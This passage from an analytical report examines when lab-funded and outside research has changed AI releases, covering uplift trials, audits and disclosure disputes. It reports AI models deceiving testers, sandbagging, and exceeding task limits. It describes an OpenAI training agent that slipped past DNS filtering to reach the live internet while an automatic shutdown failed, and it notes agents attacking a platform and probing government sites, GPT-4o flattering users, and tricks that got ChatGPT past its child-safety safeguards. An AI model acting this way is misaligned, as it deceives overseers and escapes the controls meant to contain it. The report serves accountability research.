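The tobacco comparison has drawn strong objections. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that academics at one conference rejected Abdalla and Abdalla's paper as "conspiratorial." Abdalla and Abdalla themselves concede that the industries differ, since many people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and an injury is much harder to trace to an algorithm than to a cigarette. The four elite universities they studied are also not typical of academia. They chose tobacco partly because readers already react badly to it, which may lead some readers to overrate the evidence. Another important difference is that researchers often need a technology company's cooperation to study its systems at all, so if they cut ties they lose access as well as funding.

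Peer review may not catch every distortion, though some early readers thought it would. Medical journals had peer review too, and the Cochrane results suggest that a study can pass the usual quality checks and still favor its sponsor.

### Two trials of whether AI helps novices

If two groups with different funders studied the same question in the same way, a difference in their results would be some evidence of the funders' influence. Two trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology seem at first to allow this comparison.

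Researchers turned to trials with people partly because simpler tests were no longer informative. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of relevant knowledge. A high score also doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge.

Anthropic described the first trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

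Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet with AI models. The participants worked through five laboratory tasks with harmless materials and no human guidance.

| | Anthropic's trial | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
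|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a plan | Carry out laboratory procedures |
| Time | Up to two days | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Participants | Groups of 8 to 10 | 153 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Main measure | Average score for the plan | Share of people who completed all three core tasks |
| Result without AI | 25% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
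| Result with AI | 63% with Opus 4, 42% with Sonnet 4 | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Funders | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation |

Anthropic found that its own model helped a lot, but Hong and colleagues found no significant effect. Attributing the difference to the funders would be a mistake, for several reasons.

The tasks require different abilities. Language models are good at producing written plans, while laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgment that are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The scoring also differed. Anthropic's graders could give a plan partial credit, although every participant made at least one critical error. On the laboratory trial's main measure, participants who completed only two of the three core tasks received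 no credit.

The laboratory trial also had too few successes to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a lower success rate and more than a doubling.

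Other studies also point to the task as the main explanation. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped them. Anthropic ran both that pilot and the planning trial, so a change of funder can't explain why their results differed, though eight people are too few to establish much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices worked on computers rather than in a laboratory, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The one exception was a long-form test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well.

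Both trials had money from labs. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, through the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association. That study was apparently the trial by Hong and colleagues. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run that trial.

The laboratory trial's funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-person advisory board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues limited the scope for biased interpretation by registering their main outcome in advance, hiding from the assessors which group each participant was in, and publishing their analysis code. These steps would not have helped readers if the board had refused to authorize the paper.

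Anthropic had more freedom to interpret its own result. It had decided that a score ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, low enough to call a pass, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out serious help and released the model with stronger safeguards. This is evidence against a simple bias toward reassuring results, but weaker evidence against bias in general, because a lab can also benefit from seeming careful or from having a model that seems powerful.

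The more important effect of funding may be on how many such trials exist. *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six.

A better test of the funder's influence would have several groups with different funding run the same tasks with the same models and scoring. An even better test would vary who pays the researchers, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

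### Three disputes over disclosure and publication

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, left Google in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru said that Google fired her for resisting efforts to suppress the research, as Williams reports. Google employees called her departure a retaliatory firing that followed "unprecedented research censorship," according to VentureBeat. Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google, told staff that the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication, and that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation.

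The two sides disagree about Google's motive and whether Gebru resigned, but neither disputes that Google could decide whether its employees' paper went out. This kind of internal review can be a quality check, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that from censorship. Documents leaked the same month showed Google encouraging researchers to "strike a positive tone" about its technology, which made censorship a more plausible explanation but doesn't settle what happened to Gebru's paper.

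**OpenAI and FrontierMath.** The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, was about disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and Epoch needed its permission to name it publicly as the funder. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the contributing mathematicians, who numbered more than 60 according to The Decoder, that an AI company was paying for their work, so the failure to inform them was largely Epoch's own.

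The contract let Epoch test any model on the problems and publish the results. Epoch also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could check models independently. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score of about 25% accurately, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done that check. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that raised the complaint, wanted OpenAI to state publicly how it had used the data.

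In 2025 four anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two employees leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those employees, Tom Cunningham, left in September and later joined METR. Gizmodo reports that Cunningham wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was in effect becoming OpenAI's advocacy arm.

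OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work. This does not really answer the complaint, because a company could do that and also become more cautious about unwelcome findings. But the people who leave an organization over a disagreement are not a representative sample of those who worked there. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know which studies the team had started and what became of them. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, so anyone could have noticed if the results had never appeared. A lab could do the same for its economic research without revealing any results early.

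## When has research by or for a lab changed a release?

Labs and assessors often credit their testing with making a release safer. To check such a claim, a reader needs to establish that the finding came before the decision, that a decision-maker received it, and that someone in a position to know has attributed the change to it. Without that attribution, research may get the credit for a change the lab had already planned.

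Research can stop or delay a release, add safeguards to it, change a test, or change only the wording of a report. These effects differ greatly in importance, since a lab could accept many suggestions about wording and still release the same model on the same day.

It also matters who received the finding. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. An assessor whose work reaches the Safety Advisory Group has therefore reached the people who advise on a release, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

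### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest case of research stopping a release comes from inside a lab. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The evidence came from OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. Deception is harder to catch in a model that people supervise less, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the main improvement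 OpenAI expected from the model was in working without human help.

This case meets the standard of proof because the planned launch did not happen and a responsible official gave the test results as the reason. However, the decision may have been easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new flagship model to sell.

The effect may also have been more a delay than a cancellation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that in November OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

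Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. OpenAI built the model, ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Its decision went against its commercial interest, which makes the reported results easier to believe. If it had quietly lowered the standard, outsiders might never have found out.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and Astra

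Anthropic's safety framework groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the third level, ASL-3. ASL-3 adds automated filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also adds security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

The evidence came mainly from Anthropic's own tests, including the trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so. Its framework allowed it to adopt the stricter safeguards while it continued testing, and gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

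Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 strengthens the case that the tests mattered. Anthropic released it on the same day, under the less strict ASL-2. In the trial, Sonnet 4 had multiplied novices' scores by about 1.7, well below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, which Opus 4 had nearly reached. But Anthropic also knew that Opus 4 was more capable overall, so the trial was probably not the only reason for treating the models differently.

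OpenAI made a similar decision in 2026 about the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it determined that the model might have a Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the top level in its framework. It then extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%.

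OpenAI ran more evaluations and concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards.

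The monitoring rule is unusually well documented because OpenAI dated the finding and said the rule followed from it. That summer, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) for two weeks, but the cause is harder to establish. OpenAI attributed the pause to the early evidence about Astra, rapid progress in its research, and a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluations contributed, but the attack might have led to the pause even without them.

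### OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026

A separate pause followed an incident on September 20, when OpenAI was training an agent on search tasks. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

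In September, OpenAI's own monitoring found the problem within about 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for more than two hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In August, OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The response in September was much slower than this rule required.

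OpenAI itself decided to stop the affected run, and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained the decision by pointing to its safety case for the training, a structured argument from evidence that the work was safe enough. The company, quoted by IANS, said this argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption. A written safety case therefore made it easier to see why a particular finding should stop the work.

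OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1, but the wider pause seems to have started after the 20th. OpenAI announced it on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Lawmakers and technical experts were also pressing labs to slow down. OpenAI's monitoring clearly led it to stop one run, but public pressure may have contributed to its decision to stop the rest.

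On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). By November it had changed several practices, which it described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, these included:

- training models without live internet access, and having teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments;
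- pausing the work automatically if a frontier research model reaches the internet;
- stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt;
- requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

OpenAI presented these as improvements since the Hugging Face attack in July, so the September incident does not explain all of them. The automatic pause and the 35-second limit do address what went wrong in September. The pause itself affected training and testing, and OpenAI gave a different reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

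### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The best-documented commissioned assessment had a smaller effect. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, so anyone could download and modify the model. Because OpenAI could not withdraw it or add safeguards afterwards, the tests before release were especially important.

To find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model, OpenAI trained its own versions to comply with unsafe requests and to do well at biology or cybersecurity, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. It wanted to see whether those versions would reach the High capability threshold in its framework.

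OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The early results they saw came from an older model, o4-mini, so they gave their advice in time to affect the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

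OpenAI limited what reviewers could propose. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve either the tests or the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | What changed |
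|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all the models | The test |
| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate errors to the training data | The test |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity scores change as the model uses more computing to answer | Published this for one evaluation | The report |
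| State what resources a weaker attacker is assumed to have | Defined the attacker in the paper | The report |
| Separate refusals to answer from inability to answer | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Mainly the report |
| Give clear criteria for classing a model as High, and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA added, but did not publish the criteria | Part of the report |

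METR counted five of the six requests as implemented and the one on criteria as partly addressed. This count is fairly generous, since METR accepted results for a single evaluation as enough to satisfy the request about computing.

OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 5 of the 6 urgent recommendations but only 3 of the other 11. This suggests the two organizations had similar priorities, though METR may have marked as urgent some of the changes OpenAI was most willing to make.

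Across METR and the other reviewers, OpenAI reported acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's, because subtracting METR's figures leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or used different urgency labels, so counts of adopted recommendations can differ depending on who does the counting.

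The review clearly influenced OpenAI's method on an important test, ProtocolQA. This was the only one of four biology evaluations on which OpenAI's earlier o3 model had not already passed the expert baseline. METR's advice could move scores in either direction, since correcting a test that overestimated performance would lower them and training on similar material could raise them.

After the changes, gpt-oss-120b still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach the High threshold, and OpenAI then released the model.

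There is no evidence that the review changed the decision to release. METR could have influenced that decision only indirectly, if its advice had improved a test and the test had then produced an alarming result. OpenAI told METR that it classes models through a "holistic process" that considers evaluation results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether, for example, a ten-point increase in the model's score should have stopped the release.

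SecureBio's part in the testing shows the same limit. OpenAI also wanted to know whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. SecureBio found that a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open model then available for comparison. That result could have counted against a release. But two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the process. OpenAI compared them with its own model, found them competitive, and concluded that its release was unlikely to advance those capabilities significantly. Updating the comparison was reasonable, but it meant that the final answer relied on OpenAI's internal evidence.

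### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

An assessor has at least once advised a lab against a release. Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version for sabotage, deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied (Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*). According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo advised against deploying that version internally or externally.

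Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. It wrote in the system card that its own tests of early versions had found much the same behavior. It linked the problem to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and said that further training had largely fixed it.

Apollo gave Anthropic a clear finding before the release, and Anthropic did not sell the version Apollo objected to. But the published account does not show that Anthropic would have released a worse model without Apollo's advice. Labs normally train early versions further before releasing them, and Anthropic says it had seen the problem itself. Apollo may still have made the repair more urgent or more thorough.

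Apollo tested only the early version, so the evidence that Anthropic had fixed the problem came from Anthropic. If Apollo had repeated its tests on the final model, readers would have had an independent check on the fix too.

Apollo's work did affect what the public learned. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying a version of an Anthropic model, which a lab worried only about its image would have left out.

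### Warnings that did not change a release

In the best-known case of a lab going ahead with a release despite an internal warning, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

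The testers' warning was relevant and reached the people responsible for the launch in time, but they gave more weight to measured results that pointed the other way. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, so the testers had only an impression to set against those results. A test that turned their impression into a score might have helped, while independence from OpenAI would not have made much difference.

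METR's request for clear risk thresholds is a milder example because it was a recommendation about evidence, not a warning about the model. METR classed it as urgent, but OpenAI addressed only part of it and went ahead with the release.

Assessors also report unwelcome findings without advising against a release. Apollo Research found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes underperformed on purpose and showed strong awareness that it was being tested, and Anthropic released the model. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also released. These cases show that a lab can release a model without a favorable assessment, or any formal conclusion, from an outside body. They don't prove that Anthropic ignored Apollo.

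### Why published cases can mislead

Published cases may overstate the influence of research because labs choose many of the cases that become public. A lab looks responsible when it announces that it held back a model, and has little reason to describe a warning it rejected. Assessors also have reason to show donors and clients that their advice makes a difference. When several things happen at once, as in September 2026, labs and assessors can both credit the research with a decision that also had other causes.

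Other influences never become public. Apollo lists 16 system cards that include its assessments. System cards accompany releases, so an assessment that helped to stop a release might never appear on such a list. The list would therefore show almost no cancellations even if assessors had stopped several models.

Confidentiality can also hide smaller changes. Comparing drafts is one of the best ways to show what a reviewer changed. METR originally described how OpenAI's early draft of the gpt-oss paper differed from the published version, but OpenAI, which had to approve METR's text, asked METR to remove the reference to these differences.

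Developers may also respond to a test before anyone runs it. If a team knows that an assessor will look for deception, it may train the model to be more honest beforehand. The assessor then finds little deception and appears to have had no effect.

Some research changes a later model more than the one it examined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. If one of those evaluations later stops a model's release, the public explanation may mention only the failed test and not the earlier research that prompted it.

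## When have outsiders without special access changed a release or product?

Outside researchers normally test a model only after its release, so they can rarely stop a launch, but they can still get a product changed or withdrawn. Their findings are easier to date than a lab's internal tests because they publish them themselves. Showing that a company acted because of the research is harder, since journalists, regulators and lawyers are often demanding the same change by the time it acts.

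### Face-analysis products

The best-measured case is Gender Shades, a study of products that classify a face in a photograph as a man's or a woman's. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. Faces were sorted by sex and skin type. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between a product's worst and best groups.

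| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper, Gender Shades, to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii on December 19, 2017, and The New York Times covered it on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version of its product in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The evidence that the study influenced Megvii is weaker because the company said little in public, at least in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini searched.

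The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its technology, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Still, the comparison is evidence that general progress had not brought every product up to Microsoft's level by 2018. It can't separate the effect of the finding from the effect of the publicity, but Gender Shades was designed to work through publicity. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors together pressured each one not to fall behind.

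The retest was also a valuable check on IBM's own figures. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its product gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini could check the fix without IBM's permission because the product was on sale. Apollo Research, by contrast, tested only an early version of Claude Opus 4, and readers had to rely on Anthropic's account of the fix.

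The improvements may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on classifying gender, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them. This suggests that companies may improve only on the tasks that are audited. The American standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

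### Abuse images in a training dataset

LAION, a nonprofit research organization, published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images with accompanying text. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, started to examine the dataset in September 2023 after another researcher suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material.

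Thiel's team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so nobody on the team had to view the images. The team reported the matches to child protection organizations in the United States and Canada, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

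LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. LAION (2024) wrote that the Stanford report prompted the withdrawal, so the attribution is unusually clear. On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and two child protection organizations. LAION did not open the links and thinks many were already dead, so 2,236 is an upper limit on how many of them led to abuse material.

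The press played a part, because LAION learned of the report from Bloomberg and not from Stanford. LAION complained that Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months, and that earlier notice would have let it act sooner. But publicity probably wasn't the main reason for the withdrawal, since an organization that learns it is distributing links to illegal images has a strong reason to stop even without press coverage.

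Withdrawing the dataset did not remove the copies that other people had downloaded, or undo the training of existing models. LAION could only urge users to delete or clean their copies. Thiel was able to inspect the dataset because it was public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the data behind their main models, so an outsider could not repeat the check on that data.

### A talking teddy bear

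In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy nonprofit, reported on Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear explained how to light a match and discussed sexual fetishes with the researchers. The chief executive of its Singapore maker, FoloToy, confirmed that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys after PIRG raised concerns (CP24, 2025).

Futurism's *Not Playing Around* notes that FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma. FoloToy told PIRG that it was acting "following the concerns raised in your report," in a statement quoted by Notebookcheck. OpenAI also suspended FoloToy's access because the company had broken OpenAI's policies. OpenAI did not credit PIRG in its statement, but the suspension came after PIRG's report, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

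This is strong evidence that outside research led a company to take a product off the market, but the effect was limited. FoloToy called the suspension temporary, and OpenAI acted against one customer rather than changing GPT-4o. A small toymaker that depends on another company's model is also easier to influence than the company that makes the model.

### Sexualized images from Grok

The evidence is much less clear for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs. On January 5, 2026, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, an analysis of more than 20,000 of the resulting images. In the analysis, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2%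 figure is rough because an AI model estimated the ages.

On January 9, Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). On January 14, xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again on January 13 and 14 and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

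There is a dated finding and a measured change, but xAI's announcement of the new limits, as PBS and DW quote it, doesn't credit any research. There were also several other possible causes. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California announced an investigation on the same day as xAI's wider restriction. Dawn's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* also lists a British investigation, a referral to French prosecutors and complaints from India. The AI Forensics figures appeared in much of the news coverage, so the research may have been one cause among many by strengthening the case for government action.

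The drop is also hard to interpret. AI Forensics took it as a sign of new safeguards, but by then only subscribers could request images, and their requests may have differed from those of other users. The announcement came late on January 14, too late to explain most of the drop.

Some well-known research on Grok was published too late to have caused the restrictions. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, separately estimated that Grok had made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) published those estimates on January 22, more than a week after xAI had acted.

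The fix was narrow, as it had been for some face-analysis products. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. Months later, Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly. Most chatbots answer in private, so outsiders can test a chatbot themselves but can't see its answers to other users.

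### ChatGPT and children

Research can also put pressure on a lab through the courts. In November 2026, CCDH published tests in which its researchers posed as children using ChatGPT. They judged 41% of the responses harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT almost never notified a parent when a simulated child seemed to be in crisis, although OpenAI had promised such notifications. These figures don't estimate how often real children get harmful answers, since the researchers chose what to ask.

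The month before, Common Sense Media, another nonprofit, found that safeguards in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). There is no evidence yet that either set of tests changed the product.

Oregon sued OpenAI in November over children's safety, and CCDH says its earlier study, *Fake Friend*, is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). CCDH has an interest in saying so. The lawsuit may be the immediate cause of any change OpenAI makes to ChatGPT, but the study would still deserve some credit if Oregon relied on it as evidence.

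### What outsiders cannot see

In all these cases, the researchers studied something that anyone could buy, use or download. Outsiders could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released it. They also could not have noticed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had reached the live internet during training. Outsiders may not know that a model exists if only a lab's employees use it.

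Outsiders also usually have only black-box access to a closed model, which means they can send it inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from white-box and outside-the-box access. White-box access also lets researchers inspect the model's weights and internal activity and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the lab built and uses the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

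Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit. Testers can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, a tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone could steal the model and run it without the filter. And a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

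Testers can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on a fraction q of prompts, and a tester tries n prompts at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million and n is 10,000, that chance is about 1%. Yet a product that answers 100 million such prompts a day would fail about 100 times a day. Real testers do better than random sampling because they look for weak points, but they still can't conclude that no failures exist because they found none.

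White-box access makes the search for inputs that cause a model to fail more efficient. A researcher can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, and use this to approach a failure step by step. Further training can bring out abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed. Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If the model's internal activity contained no trace of whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations. These methods are still imperfect, and researchers have mostly managed thorough analysis only for simple tasks.

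Three of the paper's contributors worked at Apollo Research, which sells assessments and would benefit from deeper access, but their technical argument does not depend on that interest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to the strengths of black-box testing, which examines the actual system's behavior, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The 2024 paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and discusses when auditors need more.

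The two papers are compatible, because the access a researcher needs depends on the claim being tested. PIRG needed only a few conversations to show that Kumma was unsuitable for children. Showing that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, or would not deceive its developer, requires much more access. Outsiders can therefore more easily disprove a lab's claim that its product is safe than confirm it.

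### What open weights make possible

Open-weight models remove some of these limits, because outsiders can examine their internal activity and train them further. They could, for example, try their own version of the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss-120b. A downloaded copy also stays the same, while a lab can change or retire a model that it hosts.

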